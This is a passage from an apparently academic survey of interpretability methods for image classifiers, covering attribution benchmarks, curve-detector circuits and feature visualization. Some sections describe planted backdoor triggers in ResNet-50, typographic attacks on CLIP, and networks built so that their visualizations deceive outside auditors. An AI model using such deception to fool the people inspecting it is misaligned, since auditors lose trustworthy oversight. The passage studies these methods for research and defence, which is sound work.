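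Hooker and colleagues therefore retrain:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with one attribution method.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent with the average color.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and average their test accuracy.

The better the ranking, the more accuracy should fall when the top-ranked inputs are removed. They first checked this on artificial data with 16 inputs, four of them informative, using a ranking that put the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless inputs were gone, as it should.

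On ImageNet and two smaller image sets, one of birds and one of food, the gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than random deletion at every level of deletion. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two close variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. This was unexpected, and Hooker and colleagues leave the reason open.

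One clue is that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Neighboring pixels carry similar information, so a retrained network can compensate for scattered gaps. Hooker and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM, but two later studies did, using CIFAR-10, and its smooth maps were among the best in both. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM clearly beat integrated gradients, despite the axioms that integrated gradients satisfies. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy held up until the 70 percent of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest were removed. The same study found that smoothing the maps from its own method brought them level with Grad-CAM's, so scores on the benchmark depend partly on smoothness.

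The map is also supposed to explain the original network, but the test measures the accuracy of a retrained one. If two regions carry the same information, the new network can learn from whichever remains, even if the original relied on the deleted one. The pattern of deleted pixels may also reveal the label, as in Carter and colleagues' pixel-deletion experiments, and this could help explain why some maps did worse than random. A sharp drop in accuracy is therefore good evidence for a map, but no drop is weaker evidence against it.

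Retraining takes a lot of compute, and newer rankings are often made without it. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, compared 15 methods on nine metrics, using three datasets and two classifiers. They were testing a recent family of methods that use image generators to bend the path from baseline to photograph so that the images along it look more natural. Completeness fixes the total credit, so bending the path between fixed endpoints can only move credit from one pixel to another. When they straightened the paths again, the results were the same or better.

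Changing the baseline helped more. Kavak and Wachinger's own method runs ordinary integrated gradients from several images of random noise and averages the results, which also removes the problem with black pixels. It came first on seven metrics and second on the other two. One of the nine metrics measures how fast the score falls as pixels are removed without retraining the model, so Hooker and colleagues' objection applies to it.

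### Planting a cue

Nobody knows which pixels a network used to classify an ordinary photograph, so there is no correct heat map to compare with. Experimenters can get around this by planting a cue. They paste a small picture onto some training images, give those images the same label, and check that adding the picture to other images changes the trained network's answer. They then know that the network relies on the picture and exactly which pixels the picture occupies. Researchers have also planted cues in text, but images suit the method particularly well because pasting in a picture leaves every other pixel unchanged and anyone can see whether a heat map covers it.

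Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 such triggers, known as trojans or backdoors, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four were patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog". They altered only one training image in 3,000 for each patch, yet the patches worked on 92 to 98 percent of new images. They then computed maps for 100 images containing a patch, using 16 methods, and measured the correlation between each map and the patch's true location. They repeated this with a second network, VGG-19. Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat an edge detector. The plain gradient and four other methods beat the edge detector slightly on average.

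| Method | Randomized weights | Remove and retrain | Planted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed | Worse than random | Slightly better than edge detector |
| Integrated gradients | Passed only with signs kept | Worse than random | No better than edge detector |
| Guided Backprop | Failed | Worse than random | No better than edge detector |
| Grad-CAM | Passed | Among the best (CIFAR-10) | Not tested |
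| SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | – | Much better than random | Not tested |
| Occlusion | Not tested | Not tested | Consistently better than edge detector |

Occlusion has an advantage here because a sliding square can cover a compact patch. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion has trouble with very small cues, very large cues, and sets of cues. Sets are a problem because covering one of two sufficient cues may leave the output unchanged, as in the two-pixel example.

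A user also needs to know whether a bright spot means that the network relies on what is there. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to images in one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it moved more than 85 percent of other images into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10 percent. The table shows how similar the actual maps were to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical.

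| Images with the tag | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, network relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, normal network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, network relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the network did not. For dogs, three of the methods highlighted the tag only slightly more when the network relied on it, and the plain gradient highlighted it less. None reliably revealed the blurred background.

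Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. When the classifier relied on a planted cue, unwarned participants gave it a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, which is slightly more cautious but not a rejection. Warned participants who saw SmoothGrad maps also gave it a 3. The median fell to 2 only when participants had been warned and saw results from a method that tests for concepts named by the user.

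*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and proposes a different way to score them. The 2022 data don't rule this out. For three of the four methods, the maps of tag-reliant and normal networks were only weakly similar on hand X-rays without the tag, so the maps partly reflect the difference between the networks. But a user normally has only one network, with no normal copy to compare it to.

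### Clever Hans

The best evidence for attribution maps is that they have led researchers to real flaws in datasets. People call these flaws "Clever Hans" cases, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and couldn't answer when he couldn't see them.

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both classifiers were accurate on horses. The heat map for one, a neural network, was brightest on the horse and rider. The heat map for the other, an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, was brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the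 horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag made this older classifier much less confident, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's answer.

The neural network also had a flaw, which the researchers missed when they inspected its maps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it by automatically grouping the maps by similarity. One group of airplane maps was bright along the borders, where the software had padded the pictures to make them square. For airplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and changing how the pictures were padded strongly affected the network's output.

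These successes are compatible with the poor results on unknown cues. The tag was visible in the pictures the researchers inspected, in a place where no horse could be, and they confirmed its influence by editing images. Krishna and Kamath describe a similar case, in which Grad-CAM suggested that an ImageNet network was using watermarks to recognize cartons, and researchers checked by adding watermarks to other images. In both cases, researchers drew a hypothesis from the map and tested it with edited images. The cases don't show how often maps suggest a false hypothesis or miss a real flaw, since researchers rarely write up either. Experiments with planted cues do measure this, and they suggest that both are common.

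### When the cue isn't in the picture

A heat map can only highlight what is in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows on a dataset with a planted red patch. The network mistook a sheep without a patch for a cow, and Grad-CAM couldn't reveal why, because the image had no patch to highlight. Tracing the mistake to the most influential training image, and then to the influential pixels within it, revealed the patch.

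Without the training data, researchers can instead generate images that produce the suspicious answer and look for what they have in common. Casper and colleagues tested nine ways of doing this, two of them new, on their 12 triggers. They showed the generated images to 1,000 people, who tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Each method's images were shown to 100 people, and another 100 saw images from all nine. With images from any single method, people were right at most 50 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. The best methods either used an image generator to optimize patches that fool the network or searched for natural images with a similar effect. Generating images that excite neurons inside the network helped less than generating images for the target label. No method worked for the four triggers that changed the style of the whole image, such as a wood-grain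 texture. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real flaws may be harder to find.

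## Showing what a neuron responds to, and testing the pictures on people

A heat map concerns one output for one image. To find out what a neuron inside the network responds to in general, researchers look for pictures that strongly activate it. They can run a large set of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the neuron most. Or they can use feature visualization, which starts from random noise and changes the pixels until the neuron responds strongly.

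Photographs are the network's normal input, but each one contains many things. If a neuron's top photographs all show dogs on lawns, the neuron could be detecting dogs, fur or grass. Optimization adds only what raises the activation, so in principle it separates what causes the activation from what merely appears alongside the cause. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) makes this argument and describes the version of the method that most later studies test.

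### Optimizing an image

Feature visualization changes the image and leaves the network's weights alone, the reverse of training. Let *a*(*x*) be a channel's activation on image *x*, averaged over all positions. The method looks for the image that maximizes

*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)

where *R*(*x*) is a penalty for looking unnatural and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Each step of gradient ascent moves the image a little in the direction that increases this quantity:

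*x* ← *x* + η∇(*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*))

Here η is the step size.

Optimizing an image to excite a neuron, without a penalty or some other constraint, produces mostly noise that varies from pixel to pixel and doesn't resemble anything in a real photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think this noise is closely related to adversarial examples. They attribute it partly to layers that skip positions or pool, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

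One common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. The row 0 1 0 1 0 1 has five jumps, so *R* = 5, while 0 0 0 1 1 1 has one jump, so *R* = 1. If λ = 0.5, the alternating row scores higher only if its activation is more than 2 above the other row's. But the penalty also applies to the clean edge, so this approach also suppresses edges that the neuron really detects.

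Random shifts do less damage to real edges. Before each step, the program moves, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random, so a pattern builds up only if it still activates the neuron after such changes. If alternating bright and dark pixels move by one position, every bright pixel lands where a dark one was. Some steps therefore strengthen a pattern that depends on exact alignment and others weaken it, so the changes cancel. A snout can still build up because it looks like a snout even after moving by one pixel. *Feature Visualization* used two shifts of up to 16 and 8 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5 percent, over 2,560 steps.

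The pictures also improve if the program adjusts the strengths of the waves that add up to the image, instead of single pixels. These waves, called a Fourier basis, range from broad gradations of light to fine ripples. Because broad waves are much stronger than fine ones in natural images, the program scales them to match, so that a step of a given size alters the coarse structure a lot and the fine detail only a little. The highest-scoring image stays the same, but the search takes a different path and produces smoother pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert couldn't tell whether the new basis only speeds up the search or also steers it toward different pictures.

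A single optimized image may show only part of what a neuron responds to. For one neuron in InceptionV1, the image had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimized several images together, with an extra term that favored differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron mostly detects fur. The photographs that activated the neuron most supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar color and texture.

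Researchers can make the pictures more realistic by restricting the search to images that a trained image generator can produce. The results look almost like photographs, but it's then unclear which parts of the picture come from the neuron and which from the generator.

### Naming neurons by overlap

A person still has to look at these pictures and decide what to call the neuron. Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, automates this step for a fixed list of concepts. It uses images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. For each channel, it marks the regions where the activation exceeds a high threshold and compares them with the human markings:

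overlap = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

Both counts are totals over the whole dataset. Suppose a channel is strongly active on 300 pixels, 500 pixels belong to dogs, and 200 are in both groups. Then 600 pixels are in at least one group, and the overlap is 200/600 = 0.33. The channel gets the name of the best-matching concept if the overlap is above a cutoff. The number of channels that pass gives a score for the whole network.

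*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method can only find concepts on its list, examines only single neurons, and treats matching a labeled concept as the same as being understandable. For example, a channel that responds perfectly to dogs' noses overlaps little with "dog", and it stays unnamed if "nose" isn't on the list.

### Neurons for people and ideas

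CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in the image-processing part of CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, to comic-book drawings, and to a picture of the word "spider". A face neuron in InceptionV1, by contrast, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text. Neuroscientists had described a similar human neuron in 2005, which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

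Captions are a plausible reason for the difference. A caption for a news photograph often names the people in it, so recognizing them helps a network match captions to photographs. Recognizing particular people rarely helps a network predict ImageNet labels.

Goh and colleagues judged 76 percent of a sample of 50 neurons in CLIP's last convolutional layer to be interpretable. Another 18 percent were polysemantic with understandable parts, and 6 percent made no sense to them. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 88 percent, and the researchers were judging their own explanations. CLIP can also recognize some things for which it has no obvious neuron. OpenAI reported that the model could often tell when a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but its researchers found no San Francisco neuron and no simple combination of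 neurons, such as "California" and "city", that accounted for this.

Because these neurons respond to writing as well as to objects, a written word can change the model's answer. One neuron responded to both piggy banks and the text "$$$". Goh and colleagues printed text like this onto 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing about 7 to 8 percent of the pixels, and counted how often the model's answer changed to the intended label.

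| Printed text | Intended label | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4 |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2 |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5 |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4 |

Without the text, CLIP classified 74.2 percent of the photographs correctly. Handwritten notes stuck to real objects often worked too.

The researchers found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking through the neurons, and "shark" by trying label names. So in three of the four cases, studying neurons led them to a failure they could confirm without looking inside the network. CLIP had to choose one ImageNet label, and none describes a dog with a word printed over it, so it may still have detected the dog when it chose the wrong label.

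Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) still describe CLIP and similar models as vulnerable to this attack, and have released image sets for testing it. *Dyslexify* (2026) traces the problem in CLIP's vision transformers to certain attention heads, which are attention operations that run side by side within a layer. These heads are in the second half of the network and carry information about text to the class token. Ablating them improved performance by up to 22 percent on a test with printed words, without retraining.

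### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that anyone who controls a network can make its optimized pictures depict almost anything. Their first method works because optimized images are easy to distinguish from photographs at every step of the optimization. They trained a detector, *E*, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized image, and it was right 99.49 percent of the time.

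Suppose that unit *F* responds to feathers and unit *D* to donuts. A new unit, *A*, combines them as follows, where *k* is a very large number:

*B* = ReLU(*D* − *kE*)

*C* = ReLU(*F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

*A* = *B* + *C*

For a photograph, *E* is 1, so *B* is 0 and *A* equals *F*. During feature visualization, *E* is 0, so *C* is 0 and *A* equals *D*. Unit *A* therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its optimized picture shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. They could also make the pictures show the Mona Lisa by replacing *D* with a filter in the shape of the painting.

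A second method, which needs no detector, relies on the fact that optimized images usually produce much higher activations than any photograph. It adds units that stay at zero for all photographs and take over only at these extreme levels. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made the pictures for all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. An outside auditor who relied on such pictures could be deceived, but researchers who trained the network themselves have less reason to worry.

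An ordinary network has no such circuit, but it may still process optimized images differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in an unaltered InceptionV1. They optimized images for its output labels and compared the activations these images produced in each layer with those produced by photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0. Optimized images scored about 0 against photographs of their own class through the first two thirds of the network, and higher only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

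That conclusion is too strong for this test. Photographs of cats and airplanes both have backgrounds and ordinary lighting. An optimized image lacks these, which lowers its similarity to every photograph even if it contains the right cat parts. An image could therefore score 0 despite some real resemblance. The test also covered only output units, while researchers mostly use the pictures to study neurons in earlier layers. Still, the test gives a reason to doubt that a picture excites a unit in the same way a photograph does, and looking at the picture can't resolve that doubt.

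Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing where a unit reaches its maximum and minimum guarantees little about its behavior elsewhere. For example, take two units that depend on two pixels with brightness between 0 and 1:

unit 1 = 0.9*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂

unit 2 = 0.1*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂

Both units reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their optimized images are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, unit 1 has an activation of 0.9 and unit 2 has an activation of 0.1. For neural networks in general, optimized images can't even guarantee a correct guess about whether a unit's activation is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

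This result concerns the worst case. The pictures could still be informative for most neurons in trained networks, and experiments can test this. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always with other evidence, such as photographs from the dataset.

### Can people use the pictures?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiment on whether such pictures help people predict neurons' activations. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly excited a channel in InceptionV1 and nine that produced its lowest activations. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one that excited the channel, which they would get right 50 percent of the time by guessing.

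The ten participants were right 92 percent of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82 percent when they were optimized images. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. In a second experiment, 23 people scored 91 percent with photographs and 72 percent with optimized images. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, they scored 73 percent with a photograph and 64 percent with an optimized image.

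People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than others. Channels that researchers had picked as especially clear were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. So the published examples of feature visualization may be less selective than critics feared.

Photographs had an advantage in this test because people were also choosing between photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation should predict how the network behaves on natural images. That's reasonable, but the task doesn't test the main argument for optimization, which is that it separates what causes a neuron to respond from what merely appears alongside the cause. A participant who wrongly thinks that a dog neuron detects grass will still choose correctly if the dog in the new photograph is standing on a lawn. The results show that optimized images are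 informative, but that searching the dataset is simpler and works better for this task.

### Larger and newer models

One might expect neurons to be easier to understand in larger models, which have more neurons and so less need to store several features in each. One might expect the same of models trained on more data, which tend to make decisions more like people's. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this on 767 units from nine models. The models ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images.

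More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses in the same two-choice task, and about 76,000 passed all the quality checks. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80 percent for every model. No model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse. Photographs also helped more than optimized images in every model where the researchers compared the two. Optimized images were more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but still less helpful than photographs.

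Experiments like this are expensive. Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a measure of image similarity trained to match human judgments. For each of the two new photographs, they compute

Δ = average similarity to strong references − average similarity to weak references

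The probability of a correct choice is then

*p* = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where Δ₊ belongs to the photograph that excites the unit, Δ₋ belongs to the other one, σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. Suppose the exciting photograph has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two groups, and the other has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ₊ is 0.3 and Δ₋ is −0.1, so the choice is more likely to be right than wrong. The unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such pairs.

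Across units, the score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80, close to the limit of about 0.82 set by noise in the human data. To check the score on units that people hadn't seen yet, the researchers picked those with the highest and lowest scores in InceptionV1 and a ResNet-50 and tested them on 236 people, who found the high-scoring units much easier. They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. Models that classified images more accurately tended to score lower.

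*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes other automated measures, such as how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and whether they have several unrelated themes. It also compares these measures with human judgments.

### Choosing by elimination

People can partly solve the two-choice task without understanding the neuron. If all the weak references show corn and one of the new photographs shows corn, a participant can choose the other. To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strong references with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range, which contain almost no information about what excites it. Accuracy was 60.0 percent for a ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer (46 participants), compared with the 50 percent expected.

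In the 2023 experiment, these models scored 83 and 80 percent. Subtracting the new baselines gives the vision transformer the higher score, so small differences between models in that experiment aren't reliable. The same problem probably affects the automated score, because its formula also gives a photograph a higher score for being unlike the weak references.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without this shortcut. They also tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, because neurons may mix several concepts. For each feature, participants saw an optimized image, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heat maps showing where it was active. In the "where" task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the "what" task, they described the feature in a short sentence.

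The "where" score compares the heat map's value where the person clicked with its values elsewhere in the photograph. A score of 50 corresponds to the map's average value, and 100 to its highest. Plausibility is the similarity, measured by CLIP, between a description and the image regions that activate the feature most strongly. Mismatched descriptions score about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. ViT-S and ViT-B are vision transformers trained with labels, the DINO models learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. All except ViT-S are about the same size.

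| Model | Where | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four models trained without class labels scored below ViT-B on all three measures of understanding. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for location and agreement, so confidence is a poor guide to whether people have understood a feature.

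The "where" task depends on heat maps, which can be wrong. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a second heat-map method, the scores fell but the order of the models stayed broadly similar. The experiment also covers only each model's final layer, so it can't show whether earlier layers follow the same pattern.

Larger or newer models were sometimes easier to interpret. ViT-B scored higher than the smaller ViT-S on location and agreement, and DINOv3 scored higher than its predecessor. But across the studies, interpretability did not consistently improve with the things that make models more capable. This isn't very surprising, since training rewards a network for doing its task well and usually doesn't reward it for having features people can understand.

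Colin and colleagues go further and call interpretability and performance unrelated, but they tested only six models, which is too few to establish this. The correlations between their interpretability measures and ImageNet accuracy ranged from −0.48 to −0.60. These are not statistically significant with so few models, but they could easily reflect a real tradeoff. Across 835 models, the automated score was negatively related to performance, though it shares the weakness of the two-choice task.

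The best predictor in the 2026 study was how concentrated a feature's activity was, which had a correlation of 0.91 with the "where" score. A feature active on a dog's ear gives people something to point to and name, while one active across half the image could be about the object, the background or both. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, which may explain its improvement over DINOv2. But the two models also differ in other ways, so testing this properly would require training the same model with and without that objective.

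### Weak activations, negative activations and use

Most of the two-choice results come from images that activate a neuron very strongly or very weakly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also tested less extreme photographs on two models, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a CLIP version. Accuracy dropped sharply when the new photographs came from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top, and fell further at the 95th and 85th. With optimized images as references, people were close to chance. They could recognize what activated a neuron most strongly, but had a limited understanding of how it responded to more typical images.

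Using a procedure from earlier work on curve detectors, Goh and colleagues sorted more than 400 images for a CLIP neuron associated with East Africa, without seeing how strongly each image activated it. The strongest activations came mainly from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common, mostly related to people's ethnicity. A researcher who looked only at the top images would miss this response to ethnicity, which is a possible source of bias.

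Negative activations can be informative too. Another CLIP neuron responds to Donald Trump, and more than 90 percent of the images that activated it most strongly were related to him. Before ReLU, its most negative values came from images such as rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. ReLU sets these values to zero, but the same content could still cancel positive evidence when both appear in one image. In the two-choice task, people see weakly activating images as a hint, but they never have to predict what would lower an activation.

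None of these tasks measures whether understanding a neuron helps people do anything with the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates how much an explanation improves people's predictions of a model's behavior from how much it helps them fix errors:

*P*(error fixed with explanation) − *P*(error fixed without explanation)

The experiments on neurons are closer to the first measure, but they test predictions about a single neuron rather than about the model's answer. Someone could predict a snout neuron's activation perfectly and still not know whether the network uses the neuron to recognize dogs, uses it to rule out cats, or hardly uses it at all. Finding that out requires looking at the weights that connect the neuron to later ones.

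## Reading circuits from the weights of image classifiers

Weights in a classifier's first layer connect to pixels, so displaying them as small images shows what each filter detects. Weights in later layers connect neurons to other neurons, and interpreting them requires knowing what both neurons respond to. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* uses feature visualizations to label neurons, without claiming that a visualization captures everything a neuron does. When both neurons are labeled, a person can read the weight between them as a statement such as "a short curve at this position is evidence for a longer curve".

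In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues propose studying networks this way and make three claims:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. They call this universality.

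"Zoom In" presents its claims as speculative and models them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's third claim turned out to be badly wrong. Most of the evidence for the new claims comes from InceptionV1, and the most detailed comes from ten of its neurons.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

The ten neurons are in the network's fifth layer. Each seems to detect curves at one angle, with a radius of about 60 pixels. Curves are a good test case because they are easy to draw and fall between edges, which nearly everyone agrees networks detect, and things like ears and faces, where there is more doubt.

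In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested these neurons in several ways. Images optimized to activate the neurons always showed curves, even when the optimization also rewarded variety. But many of the photographs that most activated neuron 379 showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To check, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron responded, into curves at the right angle, imperfect curves, no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees off. The categories matched different ranges of activation. Strong activations came from curves, and the most negative values before ReLU came from curves facing the wrong way.

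Strong activations are rare, however. Neuron 379 is active in only 11 percent of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the weak cases. To judge how much the weak cases matter, the researchers multiplied each activation by how often it occurs. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 100 of every 1,000 images and 300 on another 5. The weak activations add 10 × 0.1 = 1 to its average and the strong ones add 300 × 0.005 = 1.5, so the 5 images count for more than the 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of neuron 379's activity.

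The researchers attribute the remaining 45 percent to noise and to curves that Cammarata missed. They support this with pictures of what excited the neuron in each image, and many of these pictures show faint curves. This is weaker evidence than the blind sorting, because the method builds its pictures from what neurons in the previous layer respond to. Those neurons include many line and curve detectors, so the method itself could have introduced some of the faint curves.

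Tests with controlled images are more convincing. When the researchers rotated images that excited one curve detector, its response faded and the detector for the next angle responded instead. They also drew curves with different angles and curvatures. Some of these drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and changing the color or filling in the shape made little difference. Drawings of sharp corners excited the neurons less, and the response grew as the corners became rounder. We would expect these results from neurons that detect curves, but not from neurons that detect clocks.

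The same drawings also showed a weakness, since barely visible changes in angle or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The ten neurons also leave gaps between their preferred angles. Neurons that respond to curves at two angles fill some of these gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found more curve features with a sparse autoencoder.

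None of these tests shows that the network needs its curve detectors to classify images. Ablation could show this, but *Curve Detectors* only mentions the technique and reports no results from removing these neurons.

### How the network builds a curve

The weights provide independent evidence of a curve detector, because researchers can check whether they would produce one. Later layers combine edge filters into lines and short curves, and then into longer curves. At each stage, a neuron has positive weights from detectors whose preferred line runs along the shape it detects.

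Take a neuron that detects an arch, meaning a curve like the top of a circle. A 5×5 grid of weights connects it to a detector of smaller arches in the previous layer. In simplified form, the grid looks like this:

```
0  0  0  0  0
0  1  1  1  0
1  0  0  0  1
0  0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  0
```

The positive weights form an arch. If the image contains a large arch, the small-arch detector is active at all five positions. With an activation of 1 at each position and a bias of −2, the result is 5 − 2 = 3. A single stray piece of curve gives 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0.

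The neuron also has negative weights from detectors of the opposite curve, a bowl. These are useful because the small-arch detectors respond weakly to bowls, which *Curve Detectors* calls an echo. If a small-arch detector has an activation of 0.3 on a piece of a bowl and the small-bowl detector has an activation of 1, then with weights of 1 and −1, that position contributes 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 to the neuron's input. This would explain why the echoes have disappeared by the fifth layer.

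Anyone who understands this algorithm should be able to write it without copying the network's weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) did this with a circuit of about 50,000 weights. According to *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020), a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. The hand-written neurons responded to drawn curves of various angles and radii approximately as the originals do, but they were less robust to color and texture.

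The fact that the hand-written neurons detect curves is the best evidence in the project, because neurons built from a wrong account of curve detection probably wouldn't. It doesn't prove that the original network uses only this algorithm. The comparison used clean drawings, where the weights that deal with color and texture matter least, and the hand-written version is known to handle color and texture worse than the original.

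### Dogs facing left and right

A circuit deeper in InceptionV1 detects dogs' heads whether they face left or right. Olah and colleagues found that it has two mirrored pathways, one for each direction, that run through three layers. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds to both. A simpler detector would look for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

A toy version shows what the inhibition does. Let *l* and *r* be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let the final neuron compute

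ReLU(*l* − *r*) + ReLU(*r* − *l*)

If *l* is 5 and *r* is 0, the result is 5, and swapping the two values also gives 5. If a jumble of dog parts makes both values 5, the result is 0, whereas adding the evidence would give 10. The positions of the weights also fit this account. Neurons that detect a head joined to a neck have positive weights from head detectors only on the side where the head should be.

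Olah reports that removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck makes the network misclassify animals facing right. This connects a neuron to the network's answer, a kind of result missing for the curve detectors. But the slides give no error rates, so it's unclear how many of these animals the network gets wrong, or whether it does any worse on animals facing left.

### Predicting weights from symmetry

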